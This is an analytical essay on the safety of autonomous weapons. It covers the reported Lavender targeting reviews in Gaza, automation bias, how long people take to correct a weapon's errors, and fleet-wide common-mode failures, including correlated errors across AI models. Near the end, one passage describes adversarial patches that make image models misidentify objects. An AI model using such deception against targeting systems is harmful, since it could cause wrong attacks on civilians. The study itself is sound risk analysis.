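In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had relied heavily on Lavender early in the war in Gaza. He had six intelligence sources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) summarises the allegation that the human was a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation. One source said he used this time mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

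If that is accurate, the check was nearly useless, because asking only whether a target is male catches women the machine has marked but misses every man it has wrongly marked. Abraham also reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of those people would have been marked by mistake, though nobody has established how many of them Israel attacked.

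Whether 20 seconds is long enough to catch an error depends on what the supervisor has to judge. Most of the West Point cadets managed to judge an aircraft in half that time or less, but they only had to compare a few visible shapes. To judge whether a man belongs to an armed group, an officer has to consider the man's contacts, movements and past, and can hardly review those in 20 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, write that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. That explanation is compatible with quick checks, since a commander can set a low threshold and an analyst can then quickly approve whatever passes it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues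 that a percentage score helps only if analysts and commanders understand how the model produced it. It adds that other intelligence should confirm the target's identity unless the score is close to 100 percent.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor presented the documentary *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival. The title is an Israeli military term for expected collateral damage. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that the film centers on testimony from intelligence officers and soldiers, who describe large numbers of civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions. The IDF, Israel's military, "categorically" rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities or whether they had taken part in the events they described.

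The military later denied more specifically that it had let AI select targets, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses had all served in the first, without access to the later ones. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* describes air force and legal officers who took part in decisions and sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The military also acknowledged to the newspaper that people make more mistakes when they have less time, as during a hostage rescue in June 2024.

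Both sides have an interest in their version, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. But the accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Abraham himself reported in 2024 that after a human had checked a target, the bombing still depended on an assessment of collateral damage. So there may well have been several later stages, but they could catch Lavender's errors only if someone checked again who the target was. A lawyer can weigh the number of bystanders against the value of killing a militant without questioning whether the man is a militant.

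According to the NZ Herald's report, some intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether the information came from a human analyst or from AI. Participants in the Israeli experiment knew which kind of source they had. Commanders who do not know that a machine was involved cannot apply the caution that the experiment found.

Very quick approvals alone would not prove automation bias. Officers might trust the software too much, or they might doubt it and approve anyway because their superiors wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that if an army's procedures require staff to accept a machine's output, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. Training individual officers better would not fix that. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) goes further and blames the political aim. He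 argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale its old targeting procedures could not sustain, and that a human signature on every strike reveals little when approval takes seconds. His essay is openly partisan, but his point about signatures would apply to any army that values the number of targets above the quality of the checks.

### How much safety a supervisor adds

All these studies concern people who approve or supervise a machine's decisions. They help estimate how many of the machine's errors a human will catch, but they do not measure how many errors a weapon makes with no human involved.

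If a weapon's software wrongly selects a fraction *p* of the harmless objects it examines, and a human controller catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes, the weapon attacks a fraction *p* × (1 − *c*) of the harmless objects. A fully autonomous weapon has no controller to catch mistakes, so *c* is zero. The thousand drones from the earlier example examine a million civilian vehicles in total and mistake one in 20,000 for a military target. Without controllers, they attack about 50 civilian vehicles. Controllers reduce this to about 17 if they catch two-thirds of the mistakes, but only to 47 or 48 if they catch one in 20.

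Strong automation bias would therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon almost as dangerous as a fully autonomous one with the same software, but the fully autonomous one would still attack 50 civilian vehicles. Kahn's warning about a false sense of security is a good reason to distrust a rule that merely requires human approval. Anyone who wants to remove the human would have to show that the software's error rate is low enough, or that human intervention causes more harm than it prevents. The Vincennes shows that intervention can do more harm than good, at least when the human can start an attack.

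But *p* may depend on whether a human is present. Engineers who know that a controller will check every target may tolerate less accurate software, while those who build a fully autonomous weapon may have to meet a higher standard. The fully autonomous weapon could then make fewer wrong attacks overall. None of the experiments on human trust can confirm or rule this out.

Even inattentive controllers could help catch a fault that affects a whole fleet. Suppose 50 drones with the same fault each propose one wrong target to a different controller, and each controller has only a 5 percent chance of noticing. If they judge independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will notice and be able to warn the others. A fleet without controllers lacks this check. But the controllers would share the same training and misleading display, so their judgements would not be fully independent.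 The warning would also have to reach someone with the authority to stop the attacks, which took almost five minutes on the night the Gettysburg fired at two American jets.

The experiments did not test Scharre's expectation that a controller who misses the first wrong target will stop the second and third. In the aircraft experiments, participants learned whether their answers were right only during practice, so they could not discover that the adviser had misled them and stop trusting it. Scharre's view has some support, since Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people trust a system less after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. But a drone controller can lose trust in this way only after learning that the first attack hit the wrong target, and by then the next target may already be awaiting approval.

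## Whether errors outrun human intervention

A supervisor who realises that a weapon has hit the wrong target still has to stop it before it hits another. The correction delay is the time people take to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to halt the weapon and get the order through.

### Where the time goes

People are slow to notice an error when they can't see what the weapon hit. A controller two hundred miles from a drone sees only what the drone transmits, and software that has misidentified a tractor as a tank will report a destroyed tank. Scharre points out that the Patriot had no sensors that could reveal it had shot down a friendly aircraft. The War Zone's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* reports that even aboard ship, broken equipment and inexperienced sailors hamper the crews who track and identify aircraft, including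 in peaceful waters.

Confusing displays slow the diagnosis of failures. When the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant began to fail in March 1979, its operators and automatic safety devices responded within 13 seconds. But a repair tag hid the indicator light for an emergency cooling valve, so the operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left the valve closed. Another valve's light had failed, so they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that it had stuck open. On the Apollo 13 spacecraft, astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings.

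The problem is probably less severe for weapons than in these cases. A reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the operators had to find the fault before they could end the danger. A weapon's crew can usually order it to cease fire once they are convinced that it chose the wrong target, even if they don't know why it did.

The decision to stop a weapon is hardest when stopping it is dangerous too. A crew that switches off an air-defence gun during a raid may let a real missile through. Sometimes the person who knows about the mistake lacks the authority to act on it, as on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

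Distance matters because it makes the crew depend on a link that an enemy can jam. It adds almost no delay to an order, since a radio signal crosses a thousand miles in less than a hundredth of a second. The supervised weapons that Scharre surveyed in 2016 were all on ships, vehicles or bases with people present, who could send orders by wire or disable the weapon by hand. If jamming cuts off a remote weapon, then depending on its programming, it may attack only targets that a human has already approved, it may also defend itself, or it may go on attacking new targets, in which case the delay in stopping it lasts until its mission ends.

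People can also intervene within seconds. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E guided a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar, watching through a camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. But the officer had a live picture, direct control and only one weapon to watch.

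### The worst case for one weapon

The rough estimate of attack rate times delay, up to the size of the magazine, gives this formula for the largest number of wrong attacks, *N*:

*N* = min(*M*, *r* × *t*)

Here *M* is the number of shots in the magazine, *r* is the number of attacks per minute, and *t* is the correction delay in minutes. The formula assumes that every attack after the fault appears is wrong.

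Suppose a weapon attacks six targets a minute and its crew takes four minutes to stop it. It could make 24 wrong attacks in that time, or only eight if its magazine holds eight shots. The table gives the number of wrong attacks for other delays and magazine sizes at the same invented firing rate.

| Correction delay | 2 shots | 8 shots | 40 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 6 | 6 |
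| 2 minutes | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 8 | 40 |

The weapon with eight shots is empty after 80 seconds, so cutting the crew's delay from 20 minutes to two prevents no wrong attacks, while cutting it to ten seconds prevents seven. With 40 shots, the weapon takes six minutes and 40 seconds to empty, and a faster response helps if it comes within that time. In general, a weapon with *M* shots that fires *r* per minute is empty after *M*/*r* minutes, and human intervention is useful only before then. A small magazine limits the damage even if no one intervenes.

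A semi-autonomous weapon with the same fault makes only one wrong attack if its controller sees the result before approving another, however long it takes to diagnose the fault. But if the controller approves a target every minute and learns what the first missile hit only after four minutes, the weapon may have made about four wrong attacks by then. Requiring approval therefore gives less protection when reports of damage arrive more slowly than requests for the next attack.

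The rate *r* also depends on how often the weapon meets something it mistakes for a target, which may be far less often than it can fire. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 were ten days apart. Scharre credits human operators with preventing a mass fratricide, and thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could have recurred. He has some evidence for this, since a day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery. Still, these mistakes came days apart, so commanders who needed several hours to shut down the batteries could have prevented most later errors of that kind.

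### Reaction times in missile defence

Missile defence gives people the least time to approve a shot. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) lecture slides on the Patriot list flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein ballistic missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. A crew had less time than that to decide, because the radar first had to find the missile and the interceptor then had to reach it.

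The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry. ARI, an American advocacy group that works on AI policy, puts it at less than ten seconds, citing Hawley. The inquiry's figure fits better with the three minutes that reportedly passed between the computer's classification and the impact.

Ships can have even less time. In January 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, Lendon reported in CNN's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying just under the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

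ARI estimates that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time helps, up to about seven seconds. The estimate draws on research that includes a laboratory study of drivers. In the time such a missile takes to fly its last mile, a sailor might only just understand what is happening. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, but it would exempt time-critical defences, where people have the least time to decide.

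Armed forces also adopted automatic modes because an enemy can fire many missiles at once. If a crew needs ten seconds to decide on each missile and ten missiles arrive within a minute, it will have time for only six. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defences that can fire without waiting for approval, and says the reason is such saturation attacks.

Defenders may also consider a missed missile much worse than a mistaken shot. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides suggest that failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, and shooting down a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. Those numbers may be right for a nuclear or chemical missile aimed at a city and a military jet with a small crew. But the Scud that hit Dhahran killed 28 people, while the Vincennes killed 290 when it shot down an airliner.

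Speed does not always rule out human approval. The American C-RAM system protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, which arrive quickly. Its computer tracks each one, aims the gun and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a person has to press a button to confirm each target. The operator only has to check that the object is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

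Short warning times are a good argument for letting a machine fire first, but a weak one for removing the people who could stop it from firing again. A crew with too little time to aim a weapon may still have time to stop it after a wrong shot. The Gravely's crew could not have aimed at the missile by hand, but if their gun had started firing at a friendly helicopter, they would have heard it and could have shut it off.

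### Two failures in automated trading

Financial markets provide the most precise records of software making mistakes faster than people correct them, because computers log the time of every trade. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from American regulators' joint report on the crash.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures price fell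 5 percent within four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds to prevent a further cascade of sales. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

But the pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. One stock traded at a penny, according to the American share and futures regulators' minutes of a meeting that month (SEC and CFTC, 2010). By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

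The cause of the 2010 flash crash is disputed. Scharre notes that in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that independent research points to several causes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together with the other traders who buy and quickly resell, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash is therefore better evidence that one program with badly set limits can do harm than that trading programs can suddenly behave strangely.

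Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is more like a single runaway weapon. Knight, a brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who did not copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had later moved the function that stopped the program when an order was complete, and had not retested the program. The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old program.

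When the market opened, customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, and the old program kept sending out new orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before it did any damage. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because staff did not usually read messages of that type.

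At the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The figures on their screen lagged behind the trading, and the screen did not show the account's $2 million limit. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from.

The technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too. Knight had no automatic cut-off for the faulty system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Its staff had working communications and full access to their own computers, so the delay came from poor warnings, a wrong diagnosis and the lack of a plan for disconnecting the system.

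### How far the comparison holds

No outside authority can pause a war, which matters most if two sides' weapons start shooting at each other. When one army's weapon attacks the wrong target, that army can order it to stop without anyone else's agreement, just as Knight could disconnect its own servers.

Even in finance, a halt works only where someone has arranged it in advance. The pause in Chicago did not protect individual shares, so the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for single stocks. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said these pauses limited the damage from Knight's failure, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012). But Knight still lost $460 million.

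Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash, but only within limits. IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market* reported that after Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks. Unlike a death, the remaining losses could still be reversed, because they were only money, which someone can repay.

Knight's software made almost 19,000 trades for every customer order it received. It could have continued for as long as it stayed connected and other traders accepted its orders, whereas a weapon has to stop firing when it runs out of ammunition.

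The financial cases are therefore useful evidence of how long people take to correct an error, though poor evidence of how much damage a weapon could do. Knight's experts took 45 minutes even though their own firm was losing money. Soldiers might respond faster, because an explosion is harder to overlook than an e-mail and survivors may radio for help. But they might also be slowed by enemy fire, jamming or uncertainty about whether the attack was a mistake. A delay of several minutes is a reasonable assumption for a remote weapon, and a much longer one is possible.

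### When speed alone could kill thousands

A small drone would run out of missiles long before it could kill thousands of people, no matter how fast it fires or how slowly its crew responds.

A weapon that carries far more explosive could cause a mass-casualty accident through speed alone. Scharre mentions a bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance, equivalent to twenty 2,000-pound bombs. If a fully autonomous version mistakenly bombed an occupied block of flats every 30 seconds, killing 100 people each time, it would kill 2,000 people in about ten minutes. A supervisor who stopped it after two minutes would limit the deaths to about 400, but after ten minutes it would be too late to save anyone.

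An air-defence battery could kill a similar number of people without large warheads, because a single missile can destroy a full airliner. If a faulty battery shot down one airliner a minute, each with 200 people on board, it would kill 1,000 people in five minutes, about as long as the Gettysburg's ceasefire took. Five airliners would have to be within range during that time, which is plausible near a busy airport but unlikely in a war zone that airlines avoid.

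In both examples, the weapon can kill thousands before its ammunition runs out and within the correction delay. Most small drones carry too little ammunition to kill thousands, so many of them would have to make the same kind of mistake before anyone grounded them.

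## Whether identical weapons would fail together

A thousand drones can share a software fault for years without all of them causing accidents. They would attack the wrong targets together only if something triggered the fault in all of them before anyone grounded the fleet. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several seemingly independent systems fail at once.

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause of a shared failure into two parts. The root cause is the basic defect, such as a coding error. The coupling factor is what the machines share that exposes them all to the defect, such as software, maintenance staff or location.

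### Shared faults and shared triggers

Weapons of one type share many features besides their code that can make them fail together. If the software learned to recognise targets from a collection of images, every copy has the same gaps in what it learned. An update can install a new fault across the whole fleet overnight. In a war in an unfamiliar country, all the weapons can encounter objects that nobody included in the tests. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists civilian objects that resemble targets, and surroundings that change after launch, among the possible causes of failure. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one weapon can also use it against the others.

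Weapons that share a fault will fail together only if they meet its trigger at about the same time. Suppose every drone in a fleet mistakes a rare model of tractor for a missile launcher. The drones will come across such tractors on different days, if at all, so the accidents will be scattered and commanders may notice the pattern. If the drones instead mistake snow-covered lorries for launchers, many of them could fail on the morning of the first snowfall.

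Some faults in real weapons have caused failures only under rare conditions. The software fault that affected the Gettysburg's IFF was present on other ships, but only the Gettysburg is known to have shot at friendly jets. The clock error that let a Scud through at Dhahran mattered only in a Patriot battery that had run for many hours without a restart.

### A fleet of 1,000 weapons

Suppose an army sends 1,000 identical weapons on a mission, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target. If these failures are independent, the army should expect one per mission. The chance of no failures is 37 percent, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million.

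Suppose that the fault and its trigger are fully shared, so that either every weapon fails or none does. The expected number of failures is still one, but all 1,000 weapons now have a one in a thousand chance of failing together. If each wrong attack killed three people, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did, a mission in which they all failed would kill 3,000. Independent failures would kill as many people in the long run, but about three at a time.

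The fleet with the shared fault would also look safer at first. It has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 missions without a failure, while the fleet with independent failures has less than a 1 percent chance of completing even five without one.

Most real fleets probably lie between these extremes. Engineers often describe such cases with the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a machine's chance of failure, *p*, into an independent part and a shared part:

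*p* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βp*

Here *β* is the fraction of the risk that comes from shared causes. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every machine fail. If *β* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.001, the chance of a fleet-wide failure is *βp*, or one in 10,000 per mission. Over *n* independent missions, the chance of at least one fleet-wide failure is 1 − (1 − *βp*)*ⁿ*. For 1,000 missions, this is about 9.5 percent.

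| Share of the risk from shared causes | Expected single failures in 1,000 missions | Chance of at least one fleet-wide failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 percent | 990 | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 900 | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 500 | 39 percent |
| All | 0 | 63 percent |

These inputs are only illustrative. If the chance of failure were one in 100,000 and a tenth of that risk were shared across the fleet, the chance of a fleet-wide failure over 1,000 missions would be only 0.1 percent.

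According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives *β* values between 1 and 10 percent for industrial sensors, though critics find its scoring somewhat arbitrary. But much of the risk in such equipment comes from individual parts wearing out. Software does not wear out, and every copy has the same errors from the start, so *β* could be much larger for targeting software.

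However, it is pessimistic to assume that a shared cause makes every weapon fail. Engineers also use a binomial failure rate model, in which a shared cause affects the whole group but each machine fails only with a certain probability. If that probability were 20 percent, about 200 of the 1,000 weapons would fail.

An army could not easily learn *β* from experience. If *β* were 10 percent, the army would see about 900 single failures in 1,000 missions and have a 90 percent chance of seeing no fleet-wide failure. It might then conclude that the failures were independent. To be 95 percent confident that fleet-wide failures happened less than once in 10,000 missions, it would need about 30,000 missions without one. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely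 low, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

### The F-22s that turned back

The F-22s that Scharre cites are the best-known case of military aircraft failing together. On 11 February 2007, the fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa, Japan, but had to turn back. Two weeks later, a retired Air Force general told CNN that all their systems had failed at the international date line, according to the transcript in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reported that the pilots tried rebooting without success and that tanker aircraft escorted them back to Hawaii.

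The official accounts are less dramatic. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force article, mentions only a software issue affecting the navigation system, and the general in command in Hawaii called it "a minor issue". When FlightGlobal asked whether the date line was to blame, the Air Force declined to give details. The sources also disagree on the number of aircraft. Scharre says eight, FlightGlobal says 12 turned back, and Johnson says ten reached Okinawa. One software fault clearly stopped the whole group, but it is less clear how many systems failed.

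If the date line was the cause, the aircraft met it at nearly the same time because they were flying together, and none of them had crossed it on an earlier deployment. An autonomous fleet could meet similar shared triggers, such as a change of date or the first use of a new map.

The same case is also the best argument that shared software makes recovery easier. Time magazine reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, patched the software within 48 hours, and the jets reached Okinawa the following weekend. Nobody had to find a different fault in each aircraft. But the pilots noticed the failure immediately and brought the jets home. A fully autonomous weapon has no pilot, and its owner may not be able to send it a patch until it returns.

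### Programs by separate teams

An army could try to avoid shared faults by having several teams write the targeting software separately. In N-version programming, several such programs process the same data, and a vote among their outputs decides the answer. If their mistakes were independent, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million cases.

Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They used 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program processed simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object.

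Every program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs.

However, the failures were far from independent. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

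About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, as did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

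The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, whereas a large weapon's software can have millions of lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

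A recent replication supports the main result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents that write software. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contained them.

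Yet both experiments show that diversity helps. In 1986 the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Twenty-seven copies of that program would all have failed on each of those inputs. Of the 27 separately written programs, no more than eight failed on any one input, so a majority vote of all 27 would never have been wrong.

Grouping the AI-written programs in threes and taking a majority vote also reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 times each, because two of the three programs made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

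Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. A vote among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent of it when the same model had written all the programs.

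### Errors that AI models share

These experiments used ordinary programs, but newer targeting software recognises images with neural networks, whose mistakes come largely from training. There is little public research on whether military networks fail together, so most of the evidence comes from civilian AI models.

Copies of one model often repeat the same mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision models three times each on a path-following test in which the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42 and 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. Such matches would almost never happen by chance. Targeting software with less built-in randomness than these models would probably repeat its mistakes even more often.

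Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This could make it harder for an army to build a diverse fleet from the best available weapons.

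A different supplier doesn't guarantee a different product, either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can understate the chance that all of them do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. This result rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. But it suggests that a general who has checked each pair of weapons for shared errors could still underestimate the risk that the whole fleet fails together.

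Human errors seem to be more varied, which supports Scharre's argument. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is very different from recognising a tank, though.

People and image-recognition models also tend to make different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) scored the overlap between their errors at 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means they failed on exactly the same images. A human controller may therefore be a better check on targeting software than a second program, if the controller judges the image independently.

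An enemy would try to cause shared errors. A pattern that fools one copy of a model will usually fool the others under the same conditions. Such patterns sometimes fool other models too, but their effects vary. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested deceptive patches on street images unlike those they were designed for. The patches became more effective against some models and less effective against others. Several models that had mostly overlooked an object now tended to get its location wrong or mistake it for something else, while others still mostly overlooked it. A weapon that overlooks a target won't fire at it, but one that mistakes a civilian object for a target may attack it.

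### Repair, staged release and mixed designs

One way an army can limit shared failures is to repair all its weapons with one patch, as Lockheed Martin did with the F-22s. But someone must first notice the fault and understand it, and the patch can introduce a new fault into the whole fleet.

A staged release reduces that danger. For example, the army installs an update on 50 weapons first, and on the other 950 only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but poorly for those that need a rare trigger. If a shared trigger appears once in 10,000 missions, a trial of 100 missions has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. The trial group would also have to operate where the rest of the fleet will fight, or it might never encounter triggers such as snow or enemy deception.

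Releasing software in stages leaves different versions in use at the same time, which creates its own risk. Knight Capital's runaway trading began because one server was running different software from the rest.

Another option is to buy several designs. Suppose the army divides its 1,000 weapons into four groups of 250, each with different software and the same one in 10,000 chance per mission of a failure that affects the whole group. If the groups fail independently, the chance that at least one fails over 1,000 missions is about 33 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the single fleet. But each failure would involve 250 weapons instead of 1,000. At three deaths per wrong attack, it would kill 750 people instead of 3,000. Mixed designs therefore make large accidents smaller but more frequent, with the same expected number of deaths. They also give the army a chance to ground the other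 groups after the first accident.

The 1986 experiment suggests that the four groups would not be fully independent. Their programmers might all find the same part of the problem difficult, or train their software on images from the same source. The army could reduce the overlap by using different kinds of sensor as well as different programmers, since a pattern that fools a camera might not fool a radar.

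It could also put two programs in the same weapon and let the weapon attack only when their outputs match. Civilian engineers have used this method for decades. Knight and Leveson report that two separately written programs control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the crew relies on backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red when the outputs of two programs differ.

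The benefit depends on how strongly the two programs' errors are correlated. If each program wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of harmless objects, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both will accept a fraction *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general form of this formula to study pairs of language models. By one measure, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

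Suppose two targeting programs each wrongly accept one harmless object in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same harmless object once in a million. With a correlation of 0.26, it happens about once in 3,800. Requiring both to accept a target would therefore cut wrong attacks to about a quarter, rather than the thousandth expected if errors were independent. The 0.26 figure comes from language models judging written claims, so the correlation for targeting software could be much higher or lower.

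Requiring two programs to agree before a weapon attacks makes it miss more real targets, because either program can block the attack. In missile defence, that could be disastrous. A majority vote among several programs blocks fewer correct attacks, but weak programs can outvote a good one. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 91 percent.

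### Missing data on fielded weapons

There is no public record of a large fleet of autonomous weapons attacking the wrong targets at the same time. This is only weak evidence that such a failure is unlikely, since no army is known to have used such a fleet against people. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 do not settle the question either, because they had different causes.

To estimate *β* for a particular weapon, researchers would need to know how many weapons ran each version of the software, what each one encountered, and which mistakes had the same cause. Armed forces do not publish such records. In peacetime, researchers could run one targeting program on sensor recordings from many places and seasons and count how often its errors fell on the same day. That would show how weather and terrain affect the fleet, but not how an enemy might deceive it.

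## Whether large numbers make autonomous weapons a means of mass killing

A government could use autonomous weapons for mass killing just by ordering an attack, whereas a fault shared across a fleet kills the wrong people only when something triggers it. The better the weapons work, the more people such an attack would kill. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell writes that campaigners made a "strategic mistake" by concentrating on accidental targeting. He points out that a driverless car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough by military standards.

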